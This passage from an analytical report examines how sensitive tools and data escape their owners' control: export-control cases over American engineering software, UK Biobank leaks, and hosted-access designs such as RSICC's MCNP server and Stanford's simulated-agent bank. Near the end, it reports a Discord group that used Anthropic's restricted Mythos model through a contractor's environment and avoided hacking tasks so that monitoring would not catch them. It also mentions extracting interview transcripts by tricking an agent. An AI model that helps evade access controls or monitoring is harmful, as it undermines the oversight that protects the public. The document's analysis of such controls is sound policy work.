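The checks at Los Alamos were far stricter than those at UK Biobank or Meta. Wen Ho Lee worked there in the division that designs nuclear weapons and held a security clearance, which requires a government background investigation. In a December 1999 indictment, federal prosecutors accused him of moving weapon-simulation codes and related data from the laboratory's secure computers to an unclassified network, then copying them onto ten portable tapes. Most of the copying happened in 1993 and 1994, years before investigators discovered it.

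Making the tapes put the codes beyond the laboratory's control, though it did not by itself give them to anyone unapproved, because Lee was allowed to use them at work. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one of 59 charges, unlawfully retaining national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the rest. The judge apologised to Lee for the harsh conditions of nine months in jail before the plea.

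Seven of the tapes were missing. Lee said they had been destroyed, and FBI agents searched the local landfill without finding them. Prosecutors never charged Lee with passing the codes to another country, and there is no public proof that anyone else received them or that all the copies are gone. The case is good evidence that a clearance does not prevent copying, but not that the codes helped a foreign weapons programme.

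### Which leaks vetting can detect

Entry checks are a poor way to find careless researchers. A scientist's identity, employer and publications don't show whether they will one day upload the wrong folder. UK Biobank could check for earlier takedown notices when someone reapplies, and it can require training, but it has no warning of a first accident. Leaks are much easier to detect afterwards, because the data is public and software can search for it.

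Onward sharing is hard to detect, both when researchers apply and when they publish. Someone who lends a login to a student may see it as a favour and may not have intended to break the rules when applying. Checking authors' names against the list of registered users will catch some outsiders who publish, but it also flags co-authors who never accessed the data.

A seller who advertises openly can be discovered, but a private sale to one buyer may leave no trace. Vetting might exclude a would-be seller with a record of fraud or a false identity, but someone with a clean record would probably pass. The insiders who have sold licences for adversary simulators might pass too. The hospitals blamed two of the three Xianyu listings on people who had not applied, so stricter questions on the application form would not have stopped them.

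Vetting the institution could do more in such cases. Before approval, UK Biobank could ask a hospital how it controls accounts, how it supervises temporary staff and who checks that former employees have lost access. UK Biobank could then test the answers during the project. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues for this kind of continuing oversight and for holding institutions accountable for what happens to data after approval.

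UK Biobank has also penalized a whole institution, banning Second Xiangya Hospital and telling it to end all its approved projects, including any whose researchers had done nothing wrong. The hospital belongs to Central South University, which runs approved projects of its own. UK Biobank sought assurances from the university about the hospital's compliance but did not announce a ban on the university. The hospital's ban gives other hospitals a strong reason to supervise their staff, but UK Biobank could impose it only because an informant had exposed the sale.

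## Do resellers and affiliated organisations pass tools on?

A company that sells engineering software in China often doesn't know who uses it, whereas UK Biobank knows which institutions hold its data because each has signed its contract. The software company may supply a distributor, which supplies a local reseller, which then wins a contract from an institute the company has never dealt with. Procurement notices and a criminal case show that American simulation and design tools have reached Chinese military laboratories through resellers and through a company's own sales office, but nobody knows how often this happens.

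### How export law covers ordinary software

Part 810 applies to nuclear codes such as MCNP. Most other commercial software comes under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. Some of it is classified as EAR99, the category for regulated products that aren't on the department's list of sensitive ones. A company can usually send an EAR99 product to China without a licence. Stewart (2022) explains in *Addressing Gaps in US Export Controls Related to China* that the company needs one only if a listed organisation takes part in the sale, or if it knows or the government has told it that the product will serve a missile or nuclear programme.

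The Entity List dates from 1997 and at first dealt only with nuclear proliferation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation has acted, or may well act, against American security or foreign policy. It can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Supplying a listed organisation with any product under the regulations normally requires a licence, which officials usually refuse.

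Entity List restrictions used to be narrower for some organisations. BIS listed the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC), a military organisation with 18 wind tunnels, in 1999 for aiding the spread of missiles. But according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016), the licence requirements for CARDC and eleven other Chinese organisations did not cover EAR99 products until September 2016.

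The missile end-use rule, or "missile catchall", covers buyers who aren't on the list. It bars exporters from knowingly supplying any product for missile development without a licence. Matthew Borman, a senior Commerce official, told the Washington Post that the department would refuse a licence even for a pencil if it was going to a known missile maker.

A company can check the Entity List by searching for a name, but the missile rule depends on what the company knows about its customer's plans. Legally, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and investigators can infer it when someone ignores known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. Borman summarised this for exporters as "you cannot self-blind", and said it also applies to sales through distributors.

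Stewart thinks the rules encourage companies not to find out who their end users are. A company that asks its distributor for a list of end users may discover a missile institute and lose the sale. If it never asks, the government has to show that the warning signs were obvious. Stewart also pointed out that in 2022 the United States had no general rule against supplying unlisted products to the Chinese military. If the user was military but did no missile or nuclear work, a company could often sell to it legally until the Commerce Department told it to stop, so the company had little reason to report the customer.

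### What the Washington Post found

In October 2022 the Washington Post published the most detailed public study of how American engineering software reaches Chinese weapons laboratories. Its reporters read the laboratories' contract solicitations and award notices, and interviewed six Chinese scientists from military laboratories and universities. They found more than 300 sales since 2019 to dozens of organisations involved in hypersonics or missiles. The products came from almost 50 American firms, and at least 50 of the buyers were on the Entity List. Some of the sales were of hardware, such as optical instruments for wind tunnels, so the number of software sales is lower.

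One chain began with Zona Technology, an Arizona company that made aeroelasticity software. The software calculates how air flow bends a wing or fin and how the bending changes the flow. Zona developed it with help from a Pentagon grant programme that paid the company $31.6 million in total. Siemens, which has since bought Zona, advertises the software for every speed from subsonic to hypersonic.

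Zona's distributor for China was Jon Ding, who ran 2D Technology, a firm in Georgia. In 2019 Ding licensed the software to Hifar Technologies, a military supplier in Beijing. That year a Hifar representative gave a talk on recent advances in the software at a hypersonics conference hosted by CARDC. Staff from the Chinese Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics (CAAA), which designs and tests missiles, attended. A month later CAAA bought the software from Hifar.

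Hifar's website listed more than 50 military groups and suppliers as partners, including CAAA and CARDC. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, called this sort of list a "bright, bright, bright red flag". Ding had warned Hifar not to sell to restricted groups but did not check whether it complied, "because they promised me and I trust them".

Hifar could have kept the letter of that promise and still sold to CAAA, which was not on the Entity List. The sale was illegal only if someone in the chain without a licence knew the software would help develop missiles. Zona's chief executive, P.C. Chen, said he knew of no direct sale to CAAA. Hifar did not answer the reporters, and the Commerce Department would not say whether anyone had applied for a licence. The documents therefore show that a missile institute bought the software, but not that anyone broke the law.

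They also do not show what CAAA did with the software. Two Chinese military scientists said that CAAA had been instrumental in designing the hypersonic vehicle that China flew around the Earth in a 2021 test, which alarmed American officials. CAAA bought the software about two years before the test, so it could have used it for that work, but the reporters could not establish that it did.

The interviews are better evidence that such software was useful in general. One scientist at a university laboratory that tests hypersonic vehicles said, "we can't do certain things without foreign technology". The scientists spoke anonymously and their laboratories may differ from others, but they had no obvious reason to overstate the value of American products. Their statements are four years old, and Chinese companies have been working on replacements.

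### Denials and borrowed copies

Several companies denied making the sales. According to procurement records, the Beijing Institute of Technology bought software made by Ansys, a large American engineering simulation company, in 2020, shortly after BIS listed the institute. The seller was Beijing Iwintall, a subsidiary of Ansys's Chinese partner, Pera Global. Ansys said it had no record of this sale or of sales to two other military institutions the reporters asked about, and added that piracy was common in the industry. Metacomp, a Californian maker of aerodynamics software, said it did not know whether or how CAAA had acquired its product.

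Both the notices and the denials could be accurate. An award notice shows that an institute agreed to buy a product from a reseller. The reseller might have supplied a pirated copy, or one that Ansys had licensed to a different customer. The copy's source affects who is to blame, but it matters less for confinement, because the institute may have working software either way.

The institutions in Ansys's denial included the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to China's Central Military Commission. The South China Morning Post's *US software fuels China's military research, despite Washington ban* describes a paper in which an NUDT team named Ansys software as the tool for most of its simulations. The team studied how hot, turbulent air in the gap between a missile's body and its fin can burn the fin at hypersonic speeds. As in the Iranian papers that name MCNP,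 the researchers openly reported using the tool, and the paper doesn't show how they got it.

Timing can also explain part of the record. The Beijing Institute of Technology bought Siemens software in December 2020 through Transemic, a Siemens partner. The award notice appeared a few days after the institute was listed, so the parties had probably been negotiating before then. The listing still applied to any later delivery, but the case shows how easily a sale can already be under way when the list changes.

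Once one institute has a copy, others may not need to buy their own. A second scientist in hypersonics research told the Washington Post that software bought by one institute or private supplier is often passed freely to others, and that when a researcher needs a program for a project, "it's easy to share". This is one anonymous person's account, but it fits how any file can be shared if it works without its maker's permission. Each of the 300 sales could therefore have supplied several laboratories. Checks on distributors would not detect this, because the exporter deals with neither the institute that shares the software nor the one that receives it.

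The government responded to some of these sales. In June 2023, eight months after the investigation appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Pera Global, Iwintall and Transemic to its Entity List, along with Opturn, a distributor that had sold wind-tunnel instruments to a missile institute. *BIS Adds 43 entities under 50 entries to the Entity List* (2023) gives reasons that include hypersonic flight modelling and the use of Western software. BIS did not add Hifar or CAAA at that time. In March 2025 it listed another 27 Chinese organisations in a group whose activities included modelling weapons with proprietary software. It also listed two firms in Suzhou for selling to companies that supply listed parties, which shows that BIS sometimes acts against sellers two steps away from the restricted user.

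Stewart told the reporters that companies should never sell sensitive technology through distributors. That rule would have stopped the Zona sale, or at least forced Zona to deal with CAAA directly. But it would be expensive for a small company with no office in China, and it assumes that a company selling directly will notice who its customer is and act on what it learns.

### Cadence sold directly and still supplied a listed university

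Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, makes chip-design tools that simulate how a circuit will perform before it is manufactured. Cadence sold them in China through its own subsidiary, whose customers included NUDT. BIS had listed NUDT in February 2015 because it used American components to build the TianHe supercomputers, which officials believed were helping to simulate nuclear explosions.

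The subsidiary kept supplying the university for more than five years under another name, Central South CAD Center (CSCC). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* counts 56 exports between September 2015 and September 2020:

| What Cadence supplied | Exports | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million |
| Software | 17 | $2.6 million |
| Chip-design technology | 7 | $10.8 million |
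| Hardware and related software, lent | 22 | $9.9 million |
| **Total** | **56** | **$45.3 million** |

Software sold separately made up only about 6 percent of the value. The hardware gave Cadence more chances to discover the problem than a company that delivers only downloads would have, because its technicians had to visit the customer to install and repair it. One technician described the site as a "military based campus", and another said the people there had no email or internet access because of strict military rules.

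Many Cadence employees knew something about NUDT's listing or its link to CSCC. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that the company's export control officer emailed staff about the listing the day it happened. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Sales staff kept inviting "CSCC" customers to training events with letters that identified them as members of NUDT.

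Executives elsewhere had information that should have prompted questions. In 2016 the vice president for the Asia Pacific region wrote that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer, the reason NUDT had been listed. Cadence's database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which did not exist, but NUDT had a building at 54 Deya Road. In April 2020 a credit manager reported finding "literally nothing" about CSCC in English, and said Cadence had never obtained CSCC's financial records in nine years of credit reviews. The finance department treated this as a credit risk. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC.

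Several things kept Cadence from connecting these facts. Some employees in China hid the customer's identity from the compliance staff, and in October 2019 one had a colleague recall a weekly email and resend it without its reference to the Chinese army. Sales staff earned commissions. According to the Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence's $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks*, a single export control officer was responsible for the whole company's compliance programme. Cadence did ask CSCC in January 2019 for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved but, like Ding, it was asking the party with the most reason to lie.

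Cadence's American lawyers found the connections in about September 2020, when a change in the rules on military users led them to check customers more closely. That was five years after the first export in the charges. BIS did not add the name CSCC to NUDT's entry until June 2022, so a search of the list for CSCC during those five years would have found nothing.

The transfers continued after discovery. Cadence froze CSCC's account but then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that shared staff with both CSCC and the university. A deputy general counsel wrote that CSCC and Phytium were different parties, "but we also know they are related". Cadence transferred software and design technology to Phytium until February 2021 and stopped dealing with it in March, about a week before BIS listed it.

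In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties and forfeiture. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* also provides for three years' probation and annual compliance reports. The company had not voluntarily disclosed the violations to prosecutors.

The payment was about three times the value of the exports, so a company that put its chance of getting caught below about a third could expect to pay less in penalties, on average, than it earned in sales. The real threshold is lower because profits are smaller than sales and a conviction does other damage. But the sales staff who hid the customer earned their commissions years before the company paid anything. A large fine gives the company a reason to hire more compliance staff, but it may have less effect on what a salesperson in Shanghai enters in the customer database.

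In the same case, gaps in Cadence's systems meant that three other companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, could still download its software after they were listed. But they could not unlock most of what they downloaded, because Cadence had stopped sending them licence keys.

### The Affiliates Rule

A listing on the Entity List used to cover an organisation's branches in the same country but not subsidiaries that were legally separate companies. A listed institute could therefore set up a new company and buy through it until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed that one too. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, which restricts any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties.

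The rule adds up the stakes of different listed owners. If one listed institute owns 30 percent of a company and another owns 25 percent, the total is 55 percent and the restrictions apply. The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If listed institute A owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, the rule covers B because of A and C because of B, even though A's indirect share of C is only a quarter.

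The rule also gives exporters less reason to avoid asking who owns their customers, because they have a duty to find out and BIS can penalise them for a prohibited sale even if they did not know. If an exporter can't determine how much of a customer a listed party owns, it must settle the question, get a licence or find an exemption before shipping. A listed party can still reduce its stake to 49 percent and keep effective control. BIS treats large minority stakes and shared board members as warning signs that call for further checks, but they do not trigger the restrictions automatically.

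This makes compliance harder, because checking names against a list is no longer enough. BIS argued that companies already research ownership to comply with the Treasury's financial sanctions, which use the same 50 percent threshold. It conceded that information about owners can be scarce, particularly for private companies.

The rule applied for only about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. Ownership still matters under some other rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes one from November 2026 on remote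 access to advanced chips, in which the location of a customer's ultimate parent company is a factor.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimates that suspending the rule for a year would mean 245 fewer licence applications. That is a small number for a rule that covers every subsidiary of every listed organisation, but it probably understates the effect on trade, because companies that expect a refusal often drop the sale without applying.

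Diplomacy also affects the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the committee had approved more than 100 Chinese additions but that the administration was holding them back to avoid friction with Beijing. When BIS listed seven Southeast Asian companies in November 2026 over suspected diversion of AI chips to China, members of Congress asked why it had taken so long (*US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears*, International Business Times, 2026). An exporter that relies on the list may therefore supply an organisation that officials already consider dangerous.

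### Which cases an ownership test would have caught

Few of the known cases depended on a listed organisation owning the buyer, but the table adds one that looks closer to what BIS had in mind. Kharon's *Chinese Aerospace Institute Added to U.S. Export Control List* describes the Ningbo Institute of Technology, which the city of Ningbo and Beihang University founded as a joint venture in 2018. Beihang was already under American export controls, but the institute obtained Western technology until BIS listed it separately.

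| Recipient | Connection to a listed party | What a 50 percent test would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Hifar | Sold to military institutes | Nothing, unless it had listed owners |
| CAAA | Worked with listed institutes but was not listed | Nothing, unless listed parties owned half of it |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | Was itself listed | Nothing new, since sales already needed a licence |
| CSCC | Was another name for NUDT | Nothing new in law, but a search for owners could have exposed the alias |
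| Phytium | Shared staff with NUDT | Given a warning, or barred the sale if NUDT owned half |
| Ningbo Institute of Technology | Was a joint venture of Beihang University | Barred sales if Beihang owned half |

The Ningbo institute is the best candidate, though how the rule would have applied depends on how the founders divided ownership. The rule would have covered the institute from the start if they split it equally, but would have required only further checks if the city held 51 percent.

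In the CSCC case, the Affiliates Rule's duty to investigate could have helped more than its ownership threshold. Cadence's credit staff had searched for years for information about the customer and found none. Under the rule, a compliance officer who saw that result would have had a strong reason to stop the sales until someone identified the owners. But the officer would probably have asked the sales staff in China, who were hiding the answer. An outside firm that checked the address would have been more useful.

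An ownership test does little about independent resellers. Hifar was useful to a missile institute because it was a separate company that could buy American software and resell it. The test also does little about an institute that lends its copy to a colleague elsewhere. In both cases the tool passes through a business or professional relationship that a search of company registers won't reveal. For resellers, the more relevant measure is to find out who the final users are, a step Ding skipped.

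The Affiliates Rule would be more useful after BIS has identified a reseller. In June 2023 BIS listed Pera Global and its subsidiary Iwintall separately. Had the rule been in force, listing Pera Global would also have covered every company it owned at least half of, including any it set up later.

### How many cases nobody sees

All these cases are public because somebody left a record. Chinese institutes published their contract awards, resellers advertised their military customers, researchers named their software in journals, and Cadence's employees discussed the alias in company email. Private transfers leave much less for outsiders to find, as with UK Biobank's data.

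The records were published openly, which suggests that the people involved did not expect trouble. It is hard to judge from these records whether enforcement is working, because if the number of public award notices falls after a wave of listings, the institutes may be buying less American software, or they may have stopped publishing the notices.

But the 300 sales may include contracts that fell through, licensed sales, and lawful sales of unlisted products for civilian work, since several of the buyers also do civilian research. The total number of American software sales in China is also missing, so it is impossible to calculate what share went to weapons laboratories. Cadence's records can't show whether its competitors were more careful.

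Researchers could roughly estimate the number of hidden cases by comparing two kinds of record. Suppose 50 military institutes with a certain program appear in procurement notices, 40 appear in published papers, and 20 appear in both. The notices then cover half of the institutes in the papers. If they also cover half of all the institutes that have the program, the true number is about 100. An institute that keeps its purchases secret probably keeps its papers secret too, so the real figure would be higher.

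Random checks would be better. A software company could require its resellers to identify every end user, then choose a few at random each year and ask to see the licence and the computer that runs the program. BIS already carries out end-use checks on exported goods, and keeps an Unverified List of buyers it could not check for reasons outside the US government's control. A military laboratory would probably refuse, but its refusal would give the company a good reason to stop supplying the reseller.

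## Does keeping the tool on its owner's servers stop leaks?

A company that sells its software through resellers has to ask them who is using it. If the company hosts the software instead, no copy leaves its servers, and the company can record each job and close an account within minutes.

A hosted tool can still leak in other ways. Users can lend their logins, as seems to have happened with some of the UK Biobank data listed on Alibaba. Contractors who test or maintain the system may have access without being vetted as users are. Every user also takes away results, which can be the most dangerous thing a tool produces.

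How far a host can limit these leaks depends on what it shows users, what it records and what it lets them take away. RSICC has had a hosted version of MCNP and a few other codes since 2014. In 2024, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, by Park, Zou and colleagues, set out a plan for sharing AI agents that imitate real Americans. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed secure research environments for pathogen data.

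| Design | What the user sees | What the host records | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSICC's cloud server | The running program and its results, but no source code | All input and output files | Results, but no working copy of the program |
| Agent bank, open access | Combined answers to fixed surveys and experiments | Use of the service | The combined answers |
| Agent bank, restricted access | Each agent's answers to the researcher's own questions | Use of the service | The answers, but not the interviews behind them |
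| Pathogen data environment | Data to analyse inside a locked-down system | Who used or changed the data, when and how | Results that pass privacy and biosecurity checks |

### RSICC's cloud server

Citizens of China, India and Russia could not normally get MCNP. According to FedScoop's *Cloud server an avenue for foreign nationals to use certain U.S. nuclear codes*, RSICC set up a cloud server so that some of them could use the code, mainly those working at American laboratories, universities or businesses. About 80 people had access in the server's second year. They included researchers designing the international fusion reactor ITER and two Russians studying radiation doses to people living near Chernobyl.

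The ITER researchers had previously sent their jobs to someone at Oak Ridge, who ran the code for them. That gave RSICC close control, but a small mistake in an input file could delay the researchers a lot. On the new server, they could run the code themselves and correct errors quickly.

RSICC's server has no connection to the laboratory's ordinary computers and accepts only plain text files, so users can't upload software that might copy MCNP. It holds only executables, and Timothy Valentine, RSICC's director, said that staff had taken steps to stop them from working on any other machine. A user who wanted to pass on MCNP would therefore have to break into the server and then get the executables to run elsewhere.

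These measures don't stop someone from using MCNP for a weapon. Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that users might find "creative" applications, such as designing the core of an improvised nuclear device.

Valentine replied that RSICC keeps copies of everyone's files and that few people would do something illicit where staff could easily review it. The argument is reasonable, but deterrence depends on whether anyone reads the files. If 80 users each ran five jobs a day, staff would have 400 a day to review, and many would be ambiguous. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium could be part of a bomb design, but it is also a standard test problem for checking that a criticality code works. The result of that calculation is a single number, so a user could take it off the server by remembering it.

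Lyman also objected that the server gave access to people whom RSICC would otherwise have refused, and did not think graduate students' reactor designs justified this. Hosting is safer than sending these students a copy, but riskier than refusing them. An owner who uses hosting to admit more people may see more misuse than before, even if the program never leaks.

### The bank of 1,000 simulated people

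Park and colleagues' agents raise a different problem because they contain the life stories of real people. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. To get an answer from an agent, the software gives a language model one person's whole interview, about 6,500 words on average, and instructs it to reply as that person would.

To measure accuracy, Park and colleagues allowed for the fact that people don't always give the same answer twice:

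normalised accuracy = how often the agent matches the person ÷ how often the person gives the same answer two weeks later

On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents matched people's answers 69 percent of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 81 percent of the time, so the normalised accuracy was 0.85.

Changing people's names does little to hide who they are in a two-hour account of their lives. Stanford University therefore planned to keep the interviews on its own server and publish only a sample to show their format. Any academic who signed a usage agreement could run the study's own surveys and experiments on a chosen group of agents and get combined answers. Researchers who wanted to ask new questions or see individual answers would have to explain their purpose and the possible harm to participants, then wait for approval.

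A fixed list of questions is a serious obstacle to a propagandist who needs to test new rumours to find the most persuasive one. Combining the answers mainly protects the participants. Park and colleagues worried that users could identify people through probing questions, or get an agent to say something defamatory and attribute it to the real person.

Group totals can still reveal individual answers. Suppose 40 of the 100 agents in a group support a policy. The user then repeats the question without the group's only 84-year-old, and the result is 39 out of 99. The user now knows that the 84-year-old's agent supports the policy. A minimum group size would not prevent this, because both groups are large. The host would have to compare each request with earlier ones, which requires a log.

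An approved user might also try to copy the agents by collecting their answers, but one of Park and colleagues' experiments suggests that the copy would be poor. They built agents for 100 participants from survey answers and behaviour in economic games, without the interviews. These agents scored only 0.76 on the General Social Survey, while agents based on a few demographic facts scored 0.71 in the main study. The user's copy would probably score lower than 0.76, since the hosted agents provide predictions of people's answers instead of the answers themselves.

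The interviews would be far more useful to a thief. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 percent of each interview, the agents still scored 0.79. Someone who tricked the language model into repeating a fifth of each transcript could therefore build fairly accurate agents, and would also have private details about the participants. Park and colleagues expected attempts to get around the safeguards, and planned to monitor use and tighten access if necessary.

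Hosting also makes it easier for Stanford to keep its promise to remove participants' data if they ask at any time in the 25 years after the study. If Stanford deletes an interview from its own server, the agent based on it stops working for everyone. The team's policy brief, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (Stanford HAI, 2025), calls on policymakers and researchers to ensure suitable monitoring and consent arrangements for such agents.

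### Secure environments for pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to run their code where the most dangerous pathogen data is stored instead of downloading the data. The researchers would work on isolated virtual machines that accept no incoming internet connections and allow only approved software. Where possible, the environment would hold summaries of genetic sequences rather than the sequences themselves.

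Researchers could train AI models there, but could not export the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. Those weights would contain the dangerous abilities the models had learned from the data. Models also memorise some of their training data, so anyone with the weights might be able to extract parts of it.

Reviewers would check results before releasing them from the owner's servers. They could limit exports to statistics and harmless summaries, and block dangerous sequences, laboratory instructions and advice on improving a pathogen. Health researchers already work under similar rules. Bloomfield and colleagues cite several health data platforms as evidence that the approach works at scale, though not yet for training large AI models.

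One of those platforms is DNAnexus, whose technology UK Biobank uses. Two months after the paper appeared, UK Biobank discovered that people had taken participants' data off its platform. UK Biobank had let researchers export files without the kind of human check that Bloomfield and colleagues recommend, so the leak doesn't discredit the whole approach, but it does mean that the check is essential.

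Checking what leaves the servers will be harder for biological design than for health statistics. A health researcher usually wants an average or a trend, which a checker can release while keeping the patients' records inside. A vaccine designer needs the exact sequence of a new protein to make it in the laboratory, so statistics alone aren't enough. Before each sequence is released, somebody has to judge whether it is dangerous. Feldman and colleagues pointed out that nobody can yet do that reliably for designs unlike anything known.

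Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest measures against borrowed accounts and dishonest staff. They list facial recognition for the most dangerous data. It is harder to get round than a password or hardware key, which a researcher can lend to a colleague. The system could also look for unusual behaviour, such as a large download a week before someone leaves their job. It could contain false records that no honest project would need, so opening one would attract attention.

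Special hardware can keep even system administrators from seeing data while a computer processes it. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that hiding sensitive data throughout a research project may be impossible. Secure environments are also expensive, particularly those with enough computing power for AI. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories can use.

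### UK Biobank's limits on exports

UK Biobank has limited the size of the files that researchers can take off its platform and has planned an automatic check on what they export, though it is unclear whether the check is running yet. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets expectations for how organisations that hold genomic data and receive government funding should decide who gets access, and how approved users should reach the data.

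A size limit works well only when the thing to protect is large. An AI model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. If the host allowed 100 megabytes per export, a thief would need 140 exports to take the whole model, and all of them would appear in the log. Medical data can be much more compact. A seven-digit participant number and a four-character diagnosis code take about 13 bytes, including punctuation. A table with one diagnosis for each of UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers would be only 6.5 megabytes, which would fit in a single export.

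A limit small enough to block that table would also block many legitimate charts and results. An automatic check of each file's contents could help. UK Biobank already uses software to find participant numbers on public websites, and could look for the same patterns in exports. But its board's committee believed that the people behind the Alibaba listings had altered the tables before exporting them, so the check would have to recognise deliberately altered data. If it flagged too many files, staff would have to review thousands of harmless ones.

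### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release to the public. The company said the model's coding ability could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities." It offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, along with about 40 others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

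A small group on Discord, an online chat service, was using Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced it, which VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026) gives as 7 April. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used Mythos through a contractor's computing environment. The group had no reported connection to the Glasswing partners.

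The incident became public on 21 April, when Bloomberg published an account from a person familiar with the group, who also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks, and Bloomberg reported that it still had access. The date that access ended is not public. At the time, the Treasury Department was still trying to get access to the model through official channels.

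The group does not seem to have done any harm. Tech Brew's *random discord group got anthropic mythos before cisa* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the group's members were building simple websites. They reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. Most of the evidence comes from someone close to the group, who had a reason to make it sound harmless. The same person claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

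Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment and had found no sign that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Later news coverage does not appear to report what the investigation found, so the public account still depends largely on Bloomberg's source and Anthropic's first statement.

Anthropic's monitoring may have missed the group completely. Anthropic gave no hint in its statement that it had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. If it was looking mainly for hacking, the group's use of the model to make websites would have seemed harmless. Checking who was using the model would have been a better way to find the group than checking what they used it for.

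David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, said a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The number of users matters, but the known link in this case was to a contractor that evaluated the model, so Anthropic could have halved the number of partners without closing that route. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the Discord group had done so.

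The incident shows that hosting did not confine Mythos to approved users even for a day. The group could use the model, but nobody has reported that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut the group off, whereas Meta could not cut off people who had downloaded LLaMA. Anthropic used this power in June, when it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It had just released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public.

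Cutting off a user doesn't undo what the user has already learned. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. A criminal group that found the same flaws first could have kept exploiting them after losing access to Mythos, until Mozilla fixed them. The users did little damage in two weeks of building websites, but they could have done a great deal by searching for flaws in popular software instead.

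### Making data centres check their customers

Anthropic and UK Biobank did not want outsiders on their systems, but other hosts may be willing to serve customers the government wants to keep out. Until recently, American export law often let them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of hosted software, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Letting foreigners use commercial software on an American server did not count as exporting it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

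A company that needed a licence to send a program to a Chinese customer might therefore not have needed one to let the same customer run it remotely, though other restrictions could still apply. Similarly, a Chinese company that could not import advanced AI chips could rent them in a third country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to end this for large customers with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on shipping chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such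 as China.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving the chips. Data centres that already serve these customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

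The rule requires data centres to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A narrower rule on chip exports to China, published in January, already required recipients to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026).

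These checks would catch a Chinese company that rents chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, if the data centre identifies the parent, but not someone who borrows an approved customer's account, so they would not have stopped the Mythos group. The rule also has little effect on most engineering simulation tools, because it doesn't depend on what the customer runs, and a weapons laboratory could do a lot of aerodynamics on far fewer than 760 chips.

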